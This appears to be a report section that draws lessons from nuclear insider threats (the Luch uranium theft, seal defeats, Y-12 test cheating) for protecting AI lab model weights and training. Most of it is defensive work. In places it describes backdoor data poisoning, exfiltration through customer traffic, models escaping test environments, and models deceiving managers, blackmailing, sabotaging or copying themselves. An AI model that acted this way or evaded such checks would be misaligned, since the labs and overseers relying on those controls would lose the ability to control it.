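Potter and Sokova (2002) call the 1992 theft at Luch, in Podolsk near Moscow, the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for weapons proliferation. The thief, Leonid Smirnov, weighed the uranium and also kept the records of it. In a 1996 interview with the US television program Frontline, he said he waited for colleagues to take a smoking break, poured uranium powder into a small vial and wiped the outside clean. He then took the vial home and emptied it into a jar on his balcony. The plant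 had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched his bag.

Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, counts 25 to 30 such removals over several months. Investigators found that Smirnov had taken 1,538 grams of uranium enriched to about 90 percent. That is nearly 1.4 kg of uranium-235, which puts the material in Category II.

The theft never showed up in the plant's books because the plant accepted "irretrievable losses" of about 3 percent. Smirnov worked carefully enough to lose less than that, and he kept part of the difference. According to Camp, the theft totaled about 1 percent of the facility's material, so the allowance could have hidden roughly 4.6 kg. Sources disagree about what the percentages refer to. Smirnov told Frontline that he could take about 1 percent a month, and he told PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* that he could take 3 percent of "the recycled amount" without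 anyone noticing.

The IAEA's accounting guide addresses this weakness. An operator may estimate losses that it can't measure, but the estimate has to come from earlier engineering studies. The operator can't assume that whatever is missing got stuck in the pipes.

Smirnov told Frontline that inflation had made his salary almost worthless. He had read about an earlier theft of 1,200 grams of uranium, and he stopped stealing when he thought he had about as much. He hoped to sell the uranium for $500 at most and buy a refrigerator and a gas stove. He was on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer when he ran into some neighbors at the railway station. The police suspected the neighbors of stealing batteries, arrested all of them along with Smirnov, and searched his bag. Without that arrest, the plant might never have learned of the theft. He got three years' probation.

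### Seals and portal monitors

Tamper-indicating seals save a lot of measuring. If staff weigh a container and seal it, they can check the seal at the next inventory instead of weighing the contents again, but the inventory is then only as reliable as the seal.

In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001), Johnston concluded that most seals were highly vulnerable to simple, quick attacks. Bunn and Sagan report that the study covered 120 types, all of which could be defeated without being detected in the usual inspection. The attacks took about five minutes on average and needed only materials from a hardware store. Some high-tech seals did worse than simple ones when used as they are in the field. According to a talk at the hacker conference ShmooCon (2010), Johnston later tested 244 designs, 19 percent of which had a role in nuclear safeguards.

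Johnston also wrote that better seals, or better use of existing ones, could change these results. The tests measured how well a seal works by itself. Five minutes of tampering is more likely to be noticed beside an alert coworker than in an empty storeroom.

Portal monitors, the radiation detectors that people walk through at exits, can fail too. Bunn and Sagan describe a manufacturer that gave a security expert a radioactive sample, confident that its monitor would detect it. The expert carried the sample through undetected three times out of five. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

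Even a poor monitor would be a serious obstacle to someone like Smirnov. If it missed 60 percent of attempts, a thief who made 27 trips would have about a one in a million chance of getting through every time. A thief who hid the material on site and carried it all out at once would have a 60 percent chance, unless the larger amount was easier to detect. The one in a million figure holds only if the misses are random, because someone who finds a way of carrying the vial that always works can make as many trips as they like.

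Insiders may also know when a monitor is off. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff had to pass through an American radiation monitor and a less sensitive Russian one to reach a vault of weapons-grade material. The institute switched off the American monitor on Thursdays, because medical isotope work in the building next door released enough radiation that day to trigger it. Bunn and Sagan point out that every insider would know to plan a theft for a Thursday.

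### Who responds

When something looks wrong, such as an inventory difference or an open door that should be locked, operations staff usually investigate first, because the cause is likely to be a mistake or a fault and they know the equipment. If they suspect malice, they call security. In 2012, coolant turned up in the oil system of a backup diesel generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, a problem that a guard would probably not have noticed. The coolant would have made the generator fail in an emergency, and an internal investigation found "evidence of potential tampering".

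The IAEA says the response should depend on the type of insider:

- **Passive:** It depends on when the site finds out. If the insider has copied a shipping schedule but not passed it on, cutting off their access may be enough. If someone outside already has it, the operator should change the schedule.
- **Active, non-violent:** Operations or security staff can confront the person, who will probably stop. The IAEA considers this type of insider neutralized once the site has identified them.
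- **Active, violent:** The guard force responds as it would to an armed intruder.

Responders often won't know which type of insider they are dealing with, and a non-violent insider can turn violent when cornered. A supervisor who finds a colleague somewhere they shouldn't be can reasonably ask why, but should tell someone else first.

The IAEA also wants sites to design their procedures on the assumption that someone involved in the response could be an adversary. An insider might report a fictitious emergency to draw attention away from a theft, or use an emergency exercise as cover for one. A site can protect itself by sending responders from different departments and by not letting the person who reported an alarm close the case.

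False alarms can ruin a response even when no insider is involved. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences at Y-12, a US site in Tennessee that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. Bunn and Sagan write that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. No one checked the alarms until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall of the storage building. The protesters were lucky, but an employee could have known in advance which alarms the guards ignored.

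### Limiting the damage from sabotage

A saboteur who disables a pump may plan to disable its backup next, so a quick repair also leaves less time for a second act of sabotage. While the pump is out of service, the IAEA wants the operator to take compensatory measures, such as posting a guard at the backup, and to investigate the cause. Operations specialists can work out what else would have to fail for the damage to become serious.

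The IAEA also suggests storing spare parts away from the installed equipment and checking on them often, so that one insider can't easily destroy both. It wants the files for restoring important computer systems kept in a separate area with its own access control. If an administrator can erase both a system and its backup, a repair that would have taken an afternoon can take weeks.

If sabotage at a reactor goes further, the response is much the same as for a severe accident. Bunn and Sagan list restoring electric power quickly, keeping the core and used fuel under water, and limiting any release of radioactivity. The same equipment protects against earthquakes, which makes the expense easier to justify.

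### Watching for copies at an AI lab

Stealing model weights by copying them leaves the originals in place, so it creates no inventory difference for a lab to investigate. The lab can still borrow part of material accounting by keeping a register of every authorized copy, with its location and a person responsible for it, and regularly scanning its storage for unregistered copies. The scans could find a copy forgotten on a researcher's server, or one that a thief was keeping on site to take out later. They would not find a copy that had already left, and they could miss one that the thief had encrypted or split up.

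An AI lab has to watch who reads its model weights and what leaves its systems. For computer systems in general, the IAEA suggests recording normal network traffic and looking for departures from it. The difficulty is the number of false alarms. If monitoring software wrongly flags 1 percent of a lab's 3,000 employees on an average working day, investigators will have 30 innocent people to look into each day, or 7,500 cases a year. A patient insider can also download a little more each month until the software treats large downloads as normal. Comparing people with colleagues in similar jobs would help detect this.

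The IAEA also suggests that operators set up false targets and monitor who tries to open them, which produces fewer false alarms. A lab could create a file that looked like the weights of an unannounced model but contained random numbers. Nobody would need it for their work, so almost any attempt to copy it would deserve an investigation. The few people who set up the decoy would know to avoid it.

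### A cap on outgoing data

The large size of model weights helps a lab protect them. RAND expected leading models to keep growing, which would make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Capping outgoing data is one of the few ways to delay a thief on a computer system, because it slows the transfer no matter whose password the thief has.

Suppose a lab lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the system that holds a 2-terabyte model:

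| What the thief takes | Size | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 TB | 200 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 500 GB | 50 days |
| A tenth of the full size | 200 GB | 20 days |
| A large collection of training code | 5 GB | 12 hours |
| A document explaining a new training method | 1 MB | About 9 seconds |

The cap does not protect small secrets, and an engineer can carry an idea out of the building without using the network. The cap also has to apply to the whole system, because if each account had its own allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief with 20 accounts could take the full weights in 10 days.

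A 200-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft during that time. An alarm for transfers above 10 gigabytes a day won't catch someone who sends 9, so the lab should add up outgoing data over months, as a nuclear plant adds up its inventory differences. Even that would probably miss the theft of secrets stored as text, like those Linwei Ding took from Google over almost a year.

Customer traffic is a bigger problem, because a lab earns money by sending data out. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, so someone who could disguise the weights as ordinary replies could send out a 2-terabyte model in less than four days. In 2025, Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed that labs rerun a sample of requests and check whether the model would plausibly have given those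 replies. In their test on an open model, this slowed this kind of theft by a factor of more than 200.

The cap also doesn't cover data that someone carries out on a storage device, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold 2 terabytes. Data centers therefore need searches at the door and servers that block removable storage, even if their network controls are good.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic that looks like an attempt to steal the weights. The company expected to eventually lower the limits until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. It did not say what the limits were, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for a real model.

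In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI blocked its systems from connecting to the internet unless someone had approved the connection. But OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments in 2026. Either the rule didn't cover those environments, or the models got around it or used an approved connection. A lab should probably apply its strictest limits wherever a model runs, not only where it stores the weights.

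### Finding tampering in training

An insider who plants a hidden backdoor causes no visible problem, unlike one who sabotages a training run so that it fails, as ByteDance accused its intern of doing. Tests for backdoors also work poorly on large models. Reese and colleagues advise organizations to combine several safeguards, including checks on where their data and models came from.

For each training run, a lab can record digital fingerprints of the data, code, settings and the model at regular intervals, along with who changed what. If the model later behaves strangely, investigators can check whether the lab trained it using the approved versions. A mismatch narrows the search to people who could make changes between the approval and the run.

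Ordinary software allows a stronger check called a reproducible build. Programmers write source code, and a computer translates it into the program that runs. If the build is reproducible, two teams that separately translate the same source get identical files, so a difference shows that something interfered with one of the builds. Comparing builds could have exposed the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which makes network management software. Hackers altered the code on the company's build machine but left the stored source unchanged, and up to 18,000 customers installed the altered software.

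Training is harder to reproduce. Chips may add up the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow, so two runs that nobody has tampered with can end with different weights. A lab can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Repeating a whole $100 million run would still be too expensive, but the lab could save the model at 1,000 points and rerun 50 randomly chosen stretches for about 5 percent of the original cost. The lab would have about a 64 percent chance of rerunning at least one altered stretch if an insider had tampered with 20 of them, but only a 5 percent chance if the insider had tampered with one.

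A rerun shows only that the lab trained the model as recorded. If an insider put poisoned examples into the data before the lab took its fingerprint, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor. The insider may not need many examples. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and the number needed hardly changed between small models and one with 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so one that is more useful to an attacker might need more documents.

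Records of who added the data make such a small number of documents much easier to find. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.25 percent chance of including at least one. If investigators suspect an employee who contributed 100,000 documents, including all 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 of that employee's documents has about a 92 percent chance. Someone still has to recognize the poisoned document, which may look like an ordinary web page with an odd phrase in it.

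If the lab can tell when the tampering began, it can retrain from the last version of the model saved before then. It should keep saved versions where the people running the training can't alter them, as the IAEA recommends for recovery files. Without a reliable date, the lab may have to choose between starting over and using a model it doesn't fully trust.

### After a copy gets out

Even stolen uranium is hard to find, and Bunn and Sagan compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. But uranium is physical, so a border guard might detect it, and a bomb-maker needs a specialized laboratory and enough uranium. Smirnov knew that the 1.5 kg he stole was too little for a bomb.

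A thief with a complete copy of the weights needs only suitable computers to run the model, and the lab can't find all the copies or switch them off. After LLaMA leaked, Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people kept sharing the model over file-sharing networks that no single company controls.

Encryption is the closest a lab can come to getting a stolen copy back. If the thief took an encrypted file and the key is still inside the lab's hardware, the lab can make the file useless by destroying the key. Bunn and Sagan write that the United States has urged other countries to take a similar precaution with nuclear material by shipping it in forms that need chemical processing before anyone could use them in a bomb. Encryption doesn't help if the thief copied the weights while a server was using them in readable form.

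If the thief has a readable copy of the model, the lab has to plan for the thief using it. The lab can warn the government about what the model can do, and help software companies fix any vulnerabilities that the model is good at finding. It also needs to find out quickly how the copy got out, because the same insider may still work there when the next model is ready.

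## Testing whether the measures work

A site that has vetted its staff, divided their access and installed alarms still needs to find out whether these measures would stop a determined insider. Under the IAEA method outlined earlier, the operator estimates how likely the site is to stop the insider in each scenario, and improves its measures until they meet the authority's criteria, which depend on how serious the consequences would be and how likely the insider is to succeed.

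### One theft in numbers

The technician in the earlier scenario wants to steal highly enriched uranium powder from a fuel plant. The table gives invented figures for each of the three steps.

| Step | Chance that someone notices | Chance of responding in time, if so | Chance of stopping the theft here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the powder | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Entering a false weight | 50% | 40% | 20% |
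| Passing the exit monitor | 60% | 95% | 57% |

The technician must get through all three steps to succeed, a chance of 0.76 × 0.80 × 0.43, or about 26 percent. The site would therefore stop about 74 percent of attempts. It would notice 86 percent, so it would learn of roughly one attempt in eight too late to stop it.

Suppose the authority requires the site to stop at least 90 percent of attempts. The site has a second worker weigh every batch before the shift ends, which raises the chance of stopping the theft at the second step to 64 percent. It also buys a better monitor, which raises the chance at the third step to 76 percent. The site would now stop about 93 percent of attempts, so it passes.

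But suppose the thief is a supervisor who can both edit the weighing records and change the monitor's alarm setting. Only the first step can still stop this person, and the chance of doing so falls to 24 percent. That is the same as before the upgrades, so they haven't helped against the site's most dangerous insider. Giving the two permissions to different people would help much more. The site would stop 73 percent of thieves who could only disable the monitor and 82 percent of those who could only falsify the records. Both figures are still below 90 percent, so the site would need further improvements.

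The multiplication is valid only if the steps fail independently. But a single evacuation could empty the process area, interrupt the second weighing and hurry everyone past the monitor, all within ten minutes.

For repeated thefts, the IAEA wants evaluators to account for the chance of detection rising each time the insider repeats the act. Even the supervisor would complete ten thefts undetected only about 6 percent of the time, unless the same trick worked every time. For sabotage, evaluators should leave out the exit monitor, because a saboteur doesn't need to carry anything out. The guide makes this point but then says that evaluating exit measures "would be applicable", where it almost certainly means "would not".

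### Where the estimates come from

Performance tests supply some of the numbers. A tester can carry a radioactive sample through a monitor, or time how long guards take to reach a door. These tests need many repetitions. A monitor that detects the sample 20 times in a row could still, at the 95 percent confidence level, miss about one attempt in seven. Showing at the same confidence level that it detects at least 95 percent of attempts takes 59 successes in a row. The chance that a coworker notices someone scooping up powder is much harder to test, so evaluators rely on judgment, which makes a final figure like 93 percent less precise than it looks.

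Preventive measures are even harder to evaluate. Landers, Spence and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Mitigation Preventive Measures* that malicious acts may be rare because few people attempt them, with or without a program. Suppose that each year 1 employee in 100,000 would commit a serious malicious act if nothing prevented it. A site with 3,000 staff and no program would have a 74 percent chance of having no incidents in ten years. With a program that prevented half of these acts, the chance would be 86 percent. Ten years without an incident is therefore very weak evidence that the program works.

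The IAEA recommends testing whether the procedures are adequate and whether employees follow them. Landers and colleagues suggest repeating a random sample of completed background checks, or sending a fake applicant with a criminal conviction to see whether the site finds it. These are good tests of the checking process, but they can't show that the process keeps out future thieves and saboteurs. A site could catch every fake applicant and still hire someone like Rodney Wilkinson, the Koeberg bomber, whose record probably contained little to find.

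The IAEA suggests evaluating the measures that hinder collusion instead of every possible conspiracy. In the theft example, two insiders who each held one of the supervisor's old permissions could together bring the chance of stopping them back down to 24 percent. The site can't easily estimate how likely two people are to conspire, but it can count the pairs who could. If six people can edit the records and four others can change the monitor, there are 24 such pairs. Reducing each group to two people leaves four pairs.

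Bunn and Sagan also want managers to set up "red teams" that look for ways a group of insiders could steal material. They quote seal tester Roger Johnston's maxim that any assessment finding few or no vulnerabilities is "worthless and wrong".

### Self-assessments, the Oak Ridge model and visiting experts

Many sites begin by grading themselves. *Security Self-Assessment Toolkit for Nuclear Materials Facilities* (Noonan, Baweja and colleagues, 2021) divides an insider program into eight areas, including personnel security, material accounting and security culture. The site rates its capacity in each area as low, developing, intermediate or exemplary, then chooses which gaps to fix. The idea of levels came from research on software development that the US Defense Department funded in the late 1980s.

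Security culture means the attitudes and habits that determine whether staff take security seriously when nobody is checking. Eugene Habiger, a former security chief at the Department of Energy, told Bunn that good security is "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". In 2014, Bunn and Sagan found that regulators in most countries, including the United States, didn't require operators to have a program for assessing security culture. The IAEA has a separate guide to doing this with staff surveys, interviews, document reviews and observation.

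Surveys alone are weak evidence because most employees know which answer their managers want. Observation can be cheap and much more revealing. For example, an assessor could prop open a door that should be locked, post a guard nearby, and count how many people walk past before someone closes it.

The model from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, goes further into how to build a program. *Capability Building Progression of an Insider Threat Mitigation Program* (Coates, Bultz and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine elements for research reactors, starting with national law and a written plan and ending with evaluation, improvement and keeping the program going. Under each, it lists the tools, skills, behaviors and resources a site needs. Oak Ridge also has a version for power plants with the same title. The research-reactor version works mainly as a checklist for starting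 a program or finding what an existing one lacks. It has no numbered stages, despite the word "progression" in its title.

Research reactors are a closer match for AI labs than power plants are. Coates and colleagues describe them as places with many students, guest scientists and other temporary staff, where researchers depend on sharing information. Often a single employee handles security along with other duties, and may have no special training in it.

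Almost any site could claim to meet some items on the checklist, such as "Individuals recognize that nuclear security is important." The checklist's evaluation section calls for trained evaluators and routine assessments but doesn't set a passing score. The field more broadly has no standard method for measuring how effective insider programs at nuclear facilities are, according to *Crafting a Self-Assessment Framework for Ongoing Evaluation of Insider Threat Mitigation Programs* (Noonan and Dunning, 2025).

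Since 1995, the IAEA has also sent teams of foreign experts to review physical protection in countries that invite them, according to its *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014). Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security* describes a team from eight countries, with one IAEA staff member, that visited a power plant and a fuel plant and reviewed computer security and transport.

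Visiting reviewers may question habits that local staff no longer notice. But the state chooses whether to invite them, and the sites have time to prepare. The team also has to cover many subjects besides insiders in a short visit, so a good review does not test whether a particular employee could steal something.

### How Y-12 passed its tests

On June 26, 2003, guards at Y-12, the Tennessee site that stores weapons-grade uranium, defeated four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two members of the guard force had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

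They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been giving guards advance information since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would choose. Some said guards kept the laser equipment from registering simulated hits on them by removing the batteries, putting them in backwards, or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

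The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and two employees accused of involvement denied passing on information. Bunn and Sagan present the older cheating as established. They add that Wackenhut, the contractor, had received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in these exercises. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, Wackenhut's staff also helped plan the tests they then took part in.

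The manager caught the 2003 problem because he had a prediction to compare with the result. Other sites could do the same by asking someone independent to write down the expected outcome before each test, so that a surprisingly good result would get as much attention as a bad one.

In July 2012, guards at Y-12 ignored the alarms that three protesters set off on their way to the uranium building. In the terms of the theft example, the chance of detection was high but the chance of a timely response was close to zero, so the site would have done well on a test of the sensors alone. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms, and failures to maintain critical equipment.

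The department then sent inspectors to examine the guard force. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how it got there. The department had sent the test by encrypted email to a few trusted people for comment. One of them, who worked for the company running the site, forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor. The test and its answers then reached captains, lieutenants and ordinary guards.

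The guards' supervisors said they had mistaken the test for a training aid, although its heading identified it as a test. An officer's email had warned against leaving the questions "lying around" or letting a guard have them in hand during an audit. Everyone denied intending to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe. The federal security official who received the test for comment said that reviewing it wasn't his job, so a contractor reviewed a test of its own side's performance.

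Most of these tests concerned attacks from outside, but insiders with an interest in the result undermined the tests. Advance copies are also dangerous in themselves, because a scenario written to expose a site's weakest point would be very useful to an employee planning a theft.

### Testing people without harming them

Bunn and Sagan point out that if staff know about a test in advance, it won't show how they normally behave, but a truly realistic test could endanger the plant or the tester. An armed guard might shoot a tester who seems to be stealing plutonium. A tester who really disabled a pump could cause the accident the pump is there to prevent.

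A safer test replaces the dangerous act with a harmless one. An employee who has agreed to take part could hang a tag on a valve instead of turning it, or try to carry out a weak radioactive sample that registers on the monitor like stolen material. One person in the guards' control room would know about the test and could stop it. The test is somewhat less realistic, especially if knowing about it changes how that person behaves, but it still shows whether anyone notices the tag.

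Testers can be arrested and charged even when they have permission. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired a security company to test its courthouses. Two of the company's employees broke into one at night, set off the alarm and waited for the police. The county sheriff arrested them despite their authorization, because nobody had told the county, and they spent the night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. A nuclear site or an AI lab should get written approval from everyone with authority over the building, who may include a landlord or a cloud provider.

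Tests of honesty are more troubling. RAND's Level 4 benchmark for AI labs includes occasional integrity tests, and a lab could take this as permission to have an actor offer a researcher $50,000 for a file. If the researcher is in debt and accepts, the lab has created an offense that might not have happened otherwise. It has also learned little about how the researcher would respond to a real recruiter, who might spend a year becoming a friend first.

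Even mild deception can anger people. In December 2020, the internet company GoDaddy emailed its staff a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus to test whether they would click on suspicious links. About 500 people failed, and the company apologized after public criticism. If a lab loses its employees' goodwill this way, they may be less willing to make the reports it depends on.

It would be better to test whether people report an approach than whether they give in to one. The lab could tell all staff that such tests happen, publish only the overall reporting rate and promise not to punish anyone who fails to report a test approach.

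### What nobody has measured

No public study shows how many insider acts these programs prevent. Pooling data from many sites would help. At the rate assumed earlier, 100 sites with 3,000 staff each would have about 30 serious acts in ten years without programs, and about 15 with programs that stopped half of them. Researchers could probably detect a difference that large, but they would need reliable records of incidents, including those the sites would prefer to keep quiet. They would also need a similar group of sites with no program, which no responsible regulator would create.

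Rule changes offer a more realistic chance to test measures. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes ahead with its plan to halve random drug testing for most plant employees, it could start with half of the plants and compare them with the rest. This would measure drug use, not theft or sabotage, but the evidence would still be better than what exists for most other measures.

Bunn and Sagan found in 2014 that nuclear operators also share far less about security incidents than about safety accidents. For safety, a US industry institute inspects plants to see how well they have applied the lessons from accidents elsewhere. In 2019, *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, by Camp and Williams, still found no comparable arrangement for security. They suggested that facilities fear embarrassment and a loss of public confidence.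 They used espionage cases as evidence because few nuclear insider cases are public, while the United States alone has had more than 150 spy cases since 1947.

The situation seems to have improved only a little since then. Practitioners exchange methods more often, through the working group on insider threats and its symposiums. In August 2026, the IAEA scheduled a five-day course near Vienna on using scenarios to evaluate measures against insiders (*International Training Course on Evaluation of Preventive and Protective Measures*, 2026). The US regulator also reports to Congress each year on its security inspections, and states can report thefts and losses of material to an IAEA database. But there is still no public sign of a routine system for sites to tell each other how an insider got past their defenses.

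Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of an unrepaired weakness would help the next insider. Sites could fix the problem first and then share the account without naming the facility.

### What an AI lab could show an auditor

AI labs can test their defenses against theft far more often than nuclear sites can. A single mock attack at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 in the early 2000s, and a test with real plutonium would be reckless. A lab can create a file of random numbers the same size as its model weights, store it under the same protection and ask an engineer to try to get it out. This test puts nobody in danger, and the lab can repeat it every week.

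A score from only a few attempts is imprecise. If a lab stops 17 out of 20 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. The score also covers only the routes the testers thought of, so the lab should change the testers regularly and include some who know its systems well.

A lab could publish part of this evidence and show the rest only to an auditor or regulator:

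| Question | What the lab could publish | What it should show only to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights? | The number of people | Their names, roles and permissions |
| Would the lab stop a copy from leaving? | Number of tests, share stopped and typical time to detection | The routes tested and the alarm settings |
| Does vetting find what it should? | Share of fake applicants' convictions found | How the lab created the applicants |
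| Does access end when someone leaves? | Typical time to cancel it | Accounts that the lab missed |
| Do staff report suspicious approaches? | Share of test approaches reported | The methods used in the tests |

A very low score can help a thief even if it is published without details. A lab could give a bad result to the auditor immediately and publish it after 90 days, a common deadline for disclosing software flaws. The delay would protect the lab while it fixed the problem, without letting it hide the failure indefinitely. The evidence should not name employees who raised safety concerns unless they agree.

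An auditor also needs a standard to judge the results against. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, but lets the developers choose the measures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, commits the company to regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. The independent audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would go further by using outside standards. The public can learn little about insider risk from a report or an audit unless somebody first decides how much of that risk is acceptable.

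In the nuclear system, the state sets the required level of protection and the operator works out how to meet it. A regulator of AI labs could require that no single employee have more than a 5 percent chance of getting a full copy of the model weights out. The lab would choose its defenses, and an auditor would test them. A company should not set its own limit, because it has to pay for the protection while other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

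The government would need its own specialists to make this work. DOE Office of Inspector General staff learned at Y-12 that federal officials at many sites lacked the knowledge to comment on guards' tests, which was partly why contractors saw the tests beforehand. Auditors also need protection from the incentives that Wackenhut had. If a lab chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A public body could assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all the labs.

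Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more continuous check in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for legislation that would make frontier labs assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. These evaluators could see how staff behave between audits, and labs would find it harder to prepare for them than for a scheduled visit.

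The evaluators would also be insiders, just as the IAEA counts nuclear inspectors as insiders. Suppose 30 evaluators are split evenly among five labs. Each lab then gains six insiders. If all 30 instead rotate through every lab and keep their access, each lab gains 30 insiders, and one corrupt evaluator could betray all five labs. But evaluators who stay at one lab permanently may become too friendly with the staff they judge. Moving them every two years and canceling their old access on the day they leave would be a reasonable compromise, although they would still remember what they had seen.

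The agency that sends the evaluators should vet them, since a lab with the power to reject them could keep out its toughest critics. Evaluators would rarely need a copy of the weights and could work through the same restricted interfaces as the lab's own researchers. Their activity needs monitoring, but a log of every document they opened would show the lab what they were investigating. The agency could hold those logs and release them to the lab's security team only if there was a specific sign of theft, such as an unexplained large transfer.

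## AI systems that hold an employee's access

At an AI lab, some of the engineers, reviewers and approvers described so far are now AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves, reading files, running programs and deciding what to do next. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its production systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* reports the figure, which comes from Anthropic's own institute.

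Agents also run experiments. In a project described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing the results in a common forum. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, although people still set the priorities and decide which systems to deploy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

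An agent that investigates a failed training run may need permission to read the logs, change the code and restart the run on expensive hardware. The quickest way to grant that access is to let the agent use the login of the engineer who asked for the work.

### Whether the IAEA's definition fits

An agent can have all three advantages that the IAEA attributes to insiders. It has access to the lab's systems, it has authority if it can approve a change or direct other agents, and it can search the whole codebase in minutes, which gives it more knowledge than most employees have. But the IAEA defines an insider as "an individual" with authorized access, presumably meaning a human being, so a site that read that definition literally could leave every agent off its list of insiders.

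The motives the IAEA lists for insiders fit AI agents even less well. An agent has no debts, and it has no family that someone could kidnap to coerce it. The closest equivalent is misalignment, where a model pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

The category of unwitting insider fits much better. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers can construct input that makes an AI system produce the result they want. For example, an agent might follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, much as an employee might click on a malicious link.

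Rescorla adds that AI systems can misbehave badly with no attacker involved. An agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake has no adversary behind it and no clear intent, so the IAEA's categories don't cover it, just as they don't cover a careless CIA director. A broader word than "individual" would include agents, but it wouldn't fix this problem.

### Three proposals to treat AI as an insider

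In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Martin and Mercer argue that concepts from personnel security are useful for AI. Martin used to head a British government body that advises on protective security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, which is closer to the IAEA's "insider adversary" than to its "insider". They say the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity".

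They would classify AI insiders using some of the same questions they ask about human ones, such as whether the harm is deliberate, whether an outsider is directing it and how well it is hidden. They also ask when the problem began. A model may have a harmful tendency before the organization starts using it, or acquire one later from new data or altered instructions. Most known human insiders became threats after they were hired, but there is no comparable record for models.

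Martin and Mercer's evidence was thin in 2025. Of their four examples, one was a small robot that led twelve others out of a Shanghai showroom, and three were research results, including one in which a model traded on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. They acknowledge that such behavior doesn't require an intention to deceive. The case for concern is stronger now that OpenAI's models have escaped their testing environments and attacked other organizations.

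Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, has made a more specific proposal to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026). The paper notes that models now run on classified military networks and that the Defense Department's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. Most US insider policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency could monitor an analyst closely and ignore an AI agent that reads the same files.

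Under the proposal, the government would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that limit the harm if both testing and monitoring miss a problem. It would also define which behaviors disqualify a model from access, and revoke access when a model shows them.

US policy should be easier to extend to AI than the IAEA's guide, because it already covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so nobody would have to decide whether a model has intentions. Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Their examples of blackmail, sabotage and self-copying come mostly from research settings, and they caution that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. Their proposal also applies to government agencies and their contractors, so it would probably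 not cover most of a lab's internal research.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument to companies in October 2026. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, he wrote that companies should treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, whether or not it is malicious. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, lists seven principles from the post, including tamper-proof records, audits that don't depend on the model under review, and a way for an authorized person to stop a model mid-task.

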